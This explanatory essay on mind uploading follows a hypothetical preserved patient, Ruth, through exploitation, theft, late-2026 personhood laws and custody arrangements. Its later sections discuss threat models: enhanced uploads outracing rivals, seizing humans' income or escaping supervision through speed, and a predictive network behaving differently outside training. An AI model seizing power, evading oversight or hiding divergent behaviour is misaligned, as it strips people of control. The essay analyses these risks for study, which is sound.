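Forced labour could be almost invisible. An operator could start a copy each morning from the same rested state, give her eight hours' work and erase her in the evening. She would never ask for a holiday, because for her it would always be the first day. Bostrom and Shulman think that an AI capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it. However, they doubt that consent is enough protection, since one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass if employers wanted one. (Ruth's own consent to such conditions, given before her death,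 would not bind her copies.)

Ruth might not be able to catch the operator impersonating her sister, even if the sisters agreed on a secret word and Ruth asked for it whenever they spoke. Every message would pass through the operator's machine, and if he had searched her memories, he would know the word and could answer in her sister's voice.

In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) borrows a definition under which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish and can get it only from him, and he can withhold it as he pleases. Ruth would fit this definition. Small children do too, but Ruth would have an adult's mind and might never outgrow her vulnerability. Chomanski adds that vulnerability comes in degrees. Ruth would be less vulnerable if several independent suppliers could provide what she needs, or if her operator had less freedom to withhold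 it.

### Stealing a copy

Someone who stole an upload would have all the operator's powers over that person and no reputation to protect. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. Copying an upload leaves the original in place, so the theft might go unnoticed.

A copy of Ruth would take up 1 to 3 petabytes. Sending it over a connection of 100 gigabits a second would take between one and three days, and an alert operator might notice. A dishonest employee could instead carry the copy away on 100 drives of 30 terabytes each. Even if a stolen copy were recovered, nobody could ever be sure that the thief had not kept another.

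A thief could also steal the scan before anyone could run it. The Observer Research Foundation's *Digitising Consciousness and Cognitive Sovereignty* (2026) compares brain data with the encrypted messages that spies collect today in the hope of reading them later. A thief who copied Ruth's scan in 2060 could keep it until he was able to run it.

Keeping backups of Ruth at more sites makes it more likely that someone will steal one. If each site has a 0.5% chance of theft a year, the chance of at least one theft within a century is 39% with one site and 99% with ten. The backups that protect her from death therefore expose her to captivity, which could be much worse. The usual remedy is to encrypt the backups and divide the key among several people, so that any three out of five can restore her but no two can. This protects a stored file, but an ordinary computer has to hold her state in readable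 form while it runs her.

### What the law says in late 2026

No country appears to have a law that recognises an upload as a person. After scan-and-copy, Ruth would be legally dead, her heirs would have her property, and her upload would be data on somebody's machine. With Watanabe's artificial hemispheres, she would remain a living patient with a device attached to her until her body died. She would then lose all her rights, possibly in the middle of a conversation.

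Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed laws that rule out personhood for AI, and legislators in 12 states have introduced such measures since 2022, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). The legislators were thinking of chatbots, animals and rivers, but the wording of their measures could easily cover uploads.

The Utah statute (Utah Legislature, 2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence or an inanimate object. Its definitions, as reproduced by Counsel Stack (2026), include courts among those bodies and limit "human being" to members of the species *Homo sapiens*. Ruth's lawyer could argue that her intelligence isn't artificial because it was copied from a human brain, but he would still have to explain why the computer isn't an inanimate object.

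Tennessee's law of April 2026 leaves less room to argue that an upload is a person. FastDemocracy summarises it as excluding artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person", and an upload is a software program running on computer hardware.

An Ohio bill would do more harm to someone like Ruth. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions. A clause quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469* bars AI systems from owning property and assigns whatever they produce or manage to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating them. If that clause applied to uploads, Ruth's wages would belong to her operator.

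Many supporters of these measures want to stop people from blaming software for their own actions. A Kentucky legislator gave this reason for a bill she plans for 2027, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*. Voters in Everett, Washington, gave the Snohomish River legal rights in 2024. Three months later, a state legislator responded by proposing to deny legal status to rivers, weather, astronomical objects and AI.

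The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which tells that story, objects that none of these measures has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. The Nonhuman Rights Project is challenging Utah's law in court. AI Frontiers notes that the laws change little for now, because AI systems already had no rights, and that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood later. If Ruth spends a century in storage, the laws could stop a judge from recognising her as a person when she needs it.

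Laws on digital replicas cover a person's voice and appearance, not their mind. According to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), Tennessee passed an act in 1984 to protect Elvis Presley's estate and extended the act to cover AI in 2024. People can also sue anyone who distributes a tool made mainly to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick. California restricts digital replicas of dead performers too. Laws like these might help Ruth's family against a company selling an unauthorised chatbot of her. They could also cause trouble for a real upload, because a relative can inherit the rights to Ruth's voice and might try to stop her upload from earning money with it.

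Laws that protect brain data may not cover a scan of a dead brain. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the personal information that companies must treat as sensitive, but both define it as data from measuring the activity of the nervous system, and a scan of a dead brain records only structure. The European Union's data protection regulation does not apply to dead people's data, though member states may make their own rules for it.

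The bankruptcy of 23andMe in 2025 shows what can happen to intimate data when the company holding it fails. The American firm held genetic data on about 15 million customers. More than two dozen states went to court to stop it from selling the data without customers' consent, and nearly two million customers asked it to delete theirs. A judge still approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit led by one of the company's founders, which promised to keep to the existing privacy policy. That was a fairly good result, but it depended on who made the highest offer. Ruth could not request deletion while she was in storage, and deleting her data at someone else's request would kill her.

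### Should an upload be a legal person?

Legal personhood would protect an uploaded person from the threats that come with being property. Ruth's upload could keep her wages, sue her operator and refuse to be sold, and a prosecutor could treat her deletion as homicide. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. If Ruth's upload is conscious as she was, it is hard to say why she should have lost her rights.

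Another argument is practical and applies to AI systems in general. AI Frontiers suggests that an agent with goals and property of its own would have a reason to obey the law, because a court could take the property away. This argument doesn't depend on the agent being conscious, since corporations respond to fines in much the same way and nobody thinks they are conscious.

The case against personhood is serious, but most of it concerns AI systems that were not copied from a brain. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that natural personhood requires a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good or bad. They think today's AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that their swarm-like nature would make them unsuitable even if they were. They also fear that granting AI almost any rights would gradually lead to a "rights monster" that leaves humans powerless.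 An emulation of Ruth is a much better candidate than a chatbot, because it reproduces a brain that did have a lasting, unified consciousness. But a thousand copies of her running at once would start to resemble the swarm-like systems that Hoel and Aguirre consider unsuitable.

Liability is another problem. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents an argument by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who treats personhood as a form of limited liability. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide a risky business among many of them, each with very little money, and accident victims would collect almost nothing. If every copy of Ruth were a separate legal person, an operator could do the same with her copies, leaving each of them liable for the damage.

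A law for uploads would also need a way to recognise them. A chatbot trained on Ruth's diaries would claim to be her as firmly as an emulation would, and a judge would have no test for consciousness that could distinguish the two. A judge who chose wrongly might give her savings to a program that felt nothing, or to the company that owned it.

Some of the practical arguments for and against AI personhood are weaker than they look. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes a California rule under which people who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule holds people responsible without granting or banning AI personhood.

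Some opponents also worry that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) reply that American law already balances one person's rights against another's safety. They think a court could approve the suspension of an AI with full human rights if its state were saved and someone regularly reviewed the decision, but that permanent deletion would be much harder to justify. This distinction would suit Ruth well, provided the reviews really happened.

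The objections are good reasons not to give uploads votes or limited liability, but much weaker reasons to let an operator torture, delete or secretly copy one. The law already protects animals from cruelty without treating them as persons, and a legislature could protect uploads in the same way before deciding whether they are persons. But no legal status would protect Ruth from abuse that nobody saw, or provide the money for her electricity.

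### Guardians, hardware and custody

A trust could pay the bills. Ruth would leave money to trustees, who would have a legal duty to spend it on running her. If the trust also owned her data, the operator's creditors could not sell it if he went bankrupt. Ruth could not sue to enforce the trust, but neither can a pet, and American states already let owners leave money in trust for a pet and name someone to enforce the terms. The trustees would then be the weak point. Perry's history suggests choosing people who are waiting for revival themselves, because relatives tend to lose interest or run out of money.

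A guardian with access to the machine could also look for abuse. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting an earlier saved state of a mind examine later changes and veto them, so a guardian could run the copy of Ruth saved last year and ask her whether the current Ruth still seemed like herself. But Chomanski is pessimistic about official protectors. He cites studies that found no effect on children's wellbeing from investigations by child protective services, and little solid evidence that research ethics boards protect the people in experiments. He argues that inspectors are no more virtuous than operators, and that voters would probably know too little about uploads to hold the inspectors to account.

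Chomanski would prefer competition. Uploads who earned money could pay agencies to protect them, switch agencies if dissatisfied, and perhaps choose their citizenship too. Agencies would also have a reason to look for mistreated uploads, since each would be a potential customer. Ruth would then have several suppliers instead of one, provided she could keep her earnings. But to leave an operator, she would need her state copied to a new machine and erased from the old one. She could not check that the operator had erased it, so the worst operators could keep a copy of her after she left.

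Sandberg proposed in 2014 that emulated people should own the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. That would protect Ruth from eviction and sudden rent increases. She would need legal personhood to own anything, or a trust or company to hold the title for her. She would still need people to repair and power the machine. DeBlasio owned his wife's capsule and was devoted to her, but she would have been safer with competent strangers.

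Sandberg also suggested encrypted simulation. Cryptographers can compute on data without decrypting it, so in principle an operator could run Ruth without being able to read her memories or make precise edits. These methods are still far slower than ordinary computing. If encryption slowed her by a factor of 10,000, one second of her experience would take nearly three hours. Tamper-resistant chips, which decrypt data only inside themselves, are much faster, but their users have to trust the manufacturer.

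Even perfect encryption would not stop an operator from pausing or deleting Ruth, and he might still be able to copy the encrypted file and run it, depending on the design. Someone outside the machine would have to hold a key for her to talk to the world. Encryption would also make it harder for a guardian to see what was happening to her.

Limits on copying would address mass labour and interrogation by trial and error. They would have to allow stored backups but restrict how many copies could run at once. To enforce them, inspectors would need access to any computer powerful enough to run a mind, including private ones, as Bostrom and Shulman accept. They suggest a digital inspector with public source code that would search a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and discard its memory of everything else.

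Hidden copies might be easy to find at first because of the electricity they use. At about a kilowatt per chip, 3,500 chips would use as much as a few thousand homes. Chomanski mentions energy monitoring as a way to discover secret laboratories. Finding copies this way would become harder as computers became more efficient, and a country that refused inspections could run as many as it liked.

Public custody would remove the profit motive and reduce the risk of bankruptcy. Taxes could pay for a national archive to hold Ruth's data and a public service to run her. But a government that ran uploaded citizens could also search their memories, and Ruth could not emigrate without its permission. Some of the practitioners in McKenzie and colleagues' paper already feared that governments would seize the assets of preservation organisations or shut them down. Few states have lasted the 900 years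 that Ruth might hope for, and any later government could decide that she cost too much.

Ruth would probably do best to divide the power over her. A trust could hold the money, two operators in different countries could each keep an encrypted backup, and five people with no stake in either company could share the key. No single bankruptcy, theft or change of government would then be likely to destroy her or let a captor get her stored copies. Whoever operated the machine she was running on could still pause her. They could also read, edit and copy her unless encrypted computation became practical.

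## What risks would uploaded people pose to everyone else?

The features of software that give an operator power over an upload could also make the upload very powerful. A person with a fast computer still has only one mind, which works at one speed, but an upload could copy herself, run the copies faster than a brain and change how they think. *3. Uploading*, an essay on AI and ethics, adds that uploads could exchange information much faster than people can talk, and could perhaps merge copies that were still similar.

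In *The ethics of brain transplants and immortality*, Armstrong (2012) thought the real danger was minds that people could copy, modify, rewind and fork, because our society assumes that each person is a single individual. He expected society to adapt to immortality without much trouble.

### How much work could one upload do?

Copying and speed multiply each other. If someone runs $N$ copies of an upload at $s$ times normal speed, the years of work they do in each calendar year are

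$$L = N \times s.$$

Suppose Ruth is a contract lawyer. A thousand copies of her, already trained and running at five times normal speed, would do 5,000 years of legal work in a year, as much as 125 lawyers do in 40-year careers.

At today's prices, nobody would hire uploaded people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 assessment, estimates that one upload would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a common type of chip. Zanichelli and colleagues' figure was lower, partly because they left out the lasting changes in synapses that let a brain learn. With 20,000 chips per upload at $2 an hour each, a thousand copies would cost $350 billion a year, or $70 million for each year of work. If computing became a thousand times cheaper, a year of Ruth's work would cost $70,000, and she could compete with living lawyers.

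According to the assessment, current hardware also limits the model to about five times normal speed. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so at that speed the chips have 20 microseconds to finish each step. Simulating the neurons alone takes about 11 microseconds, which is more than the 10 available at ten times normal speed.

### Hanson's economy of copies

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) works out how cheap copies would affect wages. In its example, someone offers to pay for a copy of a contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about having copies. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which depends on whether it could earn some minimum income. If lawyers earn well above that minimum, she agrees even if the copy must borrow the money for its own hardware.

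Each new copy of an uploaded person competes for the same work, so wages fall. Even if most uploads refuse to keep copying themselves, a few willing ones will continue until the wage reaches the lowest that any of them will accept. By then, a large share of all contract lawyers, for example, may be copies of one person.

Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans* quotes Hanson's rule for where wages would settle. In symbols, the wage for a job is

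$$w = h + \frac{T}{n} + c,$$

where $h$ is the cost of the hardware, $T$ is the cost of training one upload for the job, $n$ is the number of trained copies, and $c$ is whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete. If training costs $1 million and the employer makes 10,000 copies, it adds only $100 to the cost of each. Wages therefore approach the cost of the hardware, which could be far less than a living person needs for food and rent.

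Owners of capital would gain, because total wealth would grow while labour became cheap. Hanson argued that people with shares in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer, but this depends on how much they own. Suppose two people each earn $60,000, one with savings of $20,000 and the other with $2 million, and that savings return 5% a year. If uploads cut wages to $5,000 and doubled the return, the first person's income would fall from $61,000 to $7,000, and the second's would rise from $160,000 to $205,000.

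Hanson preferred a tax on uploads and their copies to a ban, with the money going to people who lost out. He admitted that, if each copy is counted as a separate person, such a tax would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich. He thought a ban would only move uploading to another country or delay it, and that a delay would make the change more sudden because computers would be cheaper by then.

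His later book, *The Age of Em*, describes a whole society of "ems", his word for emulations. Most of them work nearly all the time for little more than the cost of running them, and most are temporary copies, deleted after a short task. Humans live comfortably on the margins of this society. According to Fitch's *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson puts the odds of the forecast being completely accurate at less than one in a thousand.

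Econlib (2016) asks why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In that case, Hanson can't predict how uploaded people would live from how ordinary humans live. Hanson himself wrote in 1994 that investors would look for capable people with extreme and pliable values, so he can hardly deny that this selection would happen. It matters to everyone else because a workforce chosen for obedience would do whatever its owners wanted.

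The claim that humans would live comfortably is another weak point. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World* objects that very intelligent uploads would find a way to take the humans' income, and that people would then die out unless the uploads supported them. Hanson answered that groups who could seize power rarely do. He gave the example that short people don't kill all the tall people, partly because some of their best friends are tall and partly because another group, such as blond people, might be next. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among ordinary people. Unlike the short people in his example, however, uploads could be cleverer than the people they threatened, and could be copies of one another who already agree on a plan.

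Scientific American also raises the possibility that uploads would not be conscious. If such uploads replaced humanity, the economy could keep growing with nobody left to enjoy it.

### Who would be first?

Hanson expected the first uploads to keep their lead because they would have a proven record and more experience than later ones. He thought billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost all jobs. He also guessed that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, if the law made it easier to experiment on their brains. Ruth could be among the first uploads without anyone having chosen her for her judgement.

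Copies could also distort elections. If every copy had a vote, anyone who could afford enough hardware could outvote a city. *3. Uploading* proposes that each original person keep a single vote, which her copies would have to share. That would protect elections, but a large family of copies would still get much of its power from its work and wealth.

A greater danger is that one upload might improve her own mind and use each improvement to make more. *3. Uploading* warns that this would be a race with a single winner, against whom even other enhanced uploads would be helpless. It argues that a virtual palace full of virtual servants might not satisfy such a ruler, because dictators also want to control other people. It adds that dictators seldom retire, because they have made too many enemies to do so safely.

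Human dictators depend on soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. A ruler who filled those posts with uploaded copies of himself would not have to persuade anyone else. The copies might still quarrel, and Hanson expected some families of copies to fight constantly, but such conflict would be an unreliable check on the ruler's power.

### Would a good person stay good?

People who tried to choose the first uploads for their character would have only weak evidence of what a candidate would do with enormous power, because her record would come from an ordinary life without it.

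Speed would also make her hard to supervise. A committee that met once a month to review the work of an upload running at five times normal speed would have five months of her life to review. At a thousand times normal speed, which current chips could not manage, she would live 83 years between meetings. She would find conversation with ordinary people unbearably slow and might talk mostly to her own copies. Hanson thought that after a few hundred or a thousand years of experience, uploads might go crazy or become unable to learn.

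Enhancement could change an uploaded person faster than the passage of time would. The 2026 assessment points out that antidepressants alter how people process emotion and that sleep deprivation badly impairs memory. Making a person far more intelligent would be a much larger change than either, and nobody knows how it would affect their values.

*3. Uploading* suggests either forbidding the most dangerous abilities or attaching conditions to them, such as giving up mental privacy or accepting supervision by an AI that people can trust. Such conditions might wrong the upload. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that acceptable AI development must avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. These aims conflict sharply for uploads. One reader of *3. Uploading* proposed editing,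 monitoring and controlling an uploaded human if humanity's survival depended on it, which would require the same powers that an abusive operator would use. The reader conceded that this would be "pretty dystopian".

### Could uploads be a route to safe AI?

Some people concerned about AI think uploading would make the world safer. Developers can't write goals directly into a modern AI, whereas an upload of a kind person would already care about other people. One plan is to upload trusted researchers and run many fast copies of them to work on AI safety. A more ambitious version would gradually enhance the uploads until they were superintelligent, in the hope that they would keep their human values.

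Others argue that an AI perfectly aligned with a particular person would have to be an upload of her. What a person wants depends on her memories, attachments and ways of thinking, so an AI that could work out what she would want in every new situation might need a model of her about as detailed as her own mind. If so, teaching an AI to serve her perfectly would be a slow way of uploading her. One proposed method trains a network to predict her actions from recordings of her brain. As training goes on, engineers use recordings made longer and longer before each action, so that the network has to learn how she makes decisions and can't read off a choice she has already made.

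A network that predicts Ruth well need not work as she does, so it might match her in training and then behave quite differently in a new situation. The argument also requires more of an AI than most people need. A good nurse can look after a patient without a complete model of his mind. An AI that served Ruth perfectly would be aligned only with Ruth, who might want things that harmed other people.

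The 2026 assessment is sceptical of the whole plan. Developers can examine an AI's internal states, and they put far more effort into testing it than anyone has put into testing a human's fitness for absolute power. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might behave like someone on drugs. People who only want to study human values can interview living people or use language models trained on human writing. *3. Uploading* reverses the usual order and argues that society would need a trustworthy AI before it had uploads, to enforce the law against enhanced ones.

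Ruth's upload would probably be safer for other people than an AI whose goals nobody understood. That is a low standard, and she would meet it only if the emulation were accurate and nobody enhanced her much.

### Might the research produce dangerous AI first?

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss the risks of AI, grants that a true human emulation might be very helpful but warns about the years before one exists. It argues that researchers will first learn to emulate parts of the brain, such as the way a patch of cortex learns. An AI company could then enlarge such a part and train it with ordinary machine learning. The result would have some of the brain's abilities without the rest of what makes people humane.

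Filling gaps with machine learning would make this worse. If modellers don't know how part of the brain works, they can train a network to do its job, but they will probably get a capable network before they get a humanlike one. A secret project might keep its methods from the companies, but according to the essay, a project of this size would probably leak over so many years.

One commenter on the essay distinguished between two kinds of knowledge about the brain. The cortex seems to run a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which AI companies would love to have. Human drives such as compassion and loneliness depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain, and knowing how these work might help people build a kinder AI. Laboratories work out about ten of these groups a year, so 3,000 would take 300 years. The commenter wants to use connectomes to speed this up, and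 thinks the risk of helping AI companies is small enough to accept.

Another commenter thought leaks hardly matter, because either governments ban advanced AI research and nobody can use the leaked methods, or they don't and the companies build superintelligence anyway. The essay's author replied that a ban would be hard to maintain if emulation research kept revealing new ways to build AI. The author also argued that the plan to use uploads for safety assumes human brains can do something important that AI still can't, and that if so, researchers will have put some of that ability into a computer before they finish the first upload.

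Emulation research could speed up AI by teaching AI companies about the brain, which is a strong objection to developing uploads in order to overtake AI. This objection weakens as AI improves, because AI companies then have less to learn from the brain. The 2026 assessment estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would make advanced AI arrive about a day sooner, since neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI progress. However, neuroscience may have contributed little because emulation has not advanced far enough.

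### Could emulation arrive in time to matter?

The 2026 assessment also argues that human uploading would almost certainly come too late to affect the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. It predicts that human emulation would take decades without AGI, citing Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, which gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date. The assessment predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten.

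AGI could then speed up the rest of the work, but some steps involve living cells and physical tissue.

| Step after AGI arrives | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Learn the rules by which neurons respond and change | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan and emulate a mouse, and check its behaviour | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan a human brain and rebuild its wiring | 2 to 4 months |

The steps mostly have to happen one after another. Neurons grown for experiments, for example, need one to three months to mature. The assessment's estimate for the total is about six months if everything works first time, and more realistically over a year.

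It estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take 16,000 microscopes and cost about $4 billion, roughly a two-thousandth of the $8.6 trillion implied by the price of recent zebrafish maps. The lower figure assumes that engineers can combine the fastest microscopes with the most detailed methods of preparing tissue, which nobody has done, and that AI will trace the neurons at almost no cost.

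There would also be few uploads at first. The assessment uses a forecast that the world will have 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If each upload needed 20,000 of them, the world's total could run 2,000 uploads, and 1% of it could run 20.

For these reasons, the assessment concludes that uploads could help only if the world stopped developing AI and waited for them. It then estimates how much an early start on the research would be worth. Suppose that a worldwide ban on AI development has a constant chance $h$ of collapsing each month, that emulation takes $T$ months, and that money spent now would save $\Delta$ months. The saving matters only if the ban collapses during those $\Delta$ months, and the probability of that is about

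$$h\,\Delta\,e^{-hT}, \quad \text{which is at most} \quad \frac{\Delta}{eT}.$$

If $T$ is 12 months and $100 million of research saves 0.3 months, the maximum is 0.9%. The assessment gives only a 1% chance that both uploads would be useful for safety and such a ban would be in place.

These estimates are rough guesses, and an AI that found a quicker way to learn the neurons' rules could shorten the timetable. A one-year delay might also matter less if the transition to advanced AI took a decade. But the estimates would have to be badly wrong for uploads to come first.

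### What if AI comes first?

Hanson expected uploads to beat AI only if AI proved hard to build. The first part of his 1994 argument is headed "If A.I. Is Hard", and he wrote that with loyal human-level AI there would hardly be any point in working. In a later talk on *The Age of Em*, he explained why he thought AI would be slow. He had asked researchers with at least 20 years in the field how far it had moved towards human abilities in that time, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way. At that rate, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

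AI progress since then has been far faster. By late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, does a growing share of their research and has proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated a worm. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) argued more cautiously for emulation as a hedge, on the view that AI will either reach human level this decade or take much longer. The hedge was reasonable, but it helps only if AI progress stalls, which has not happened so far.

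If AI comes first, Hanson's copied lawyers probably never take over the labour market. The 2026 assessment estimates that an AI could write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an upload would take several hours at $40,000 an hour. Cheaper computers would not close this gap, because they would make the AI cheaper too. AI might still make wages collapse, and people would then need capital or public support for the same reasons as in Hanson's economy.

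Ambitious people would still be a danger. A billionaire or a dictator might pay to copy and enhance himself even if his copies could never earn enough to cover the cost of running them. He would be far less likely to take over the world if trustworthy AI systems were more capable than he was. If those systems were not trustworthy, they would be a much greater threat than he was.

Ruth would be less of a threat to other people in such a world, and more dependent on them. She could not pay for her own hardware by drafting contracts if an AI would write them for pennies.
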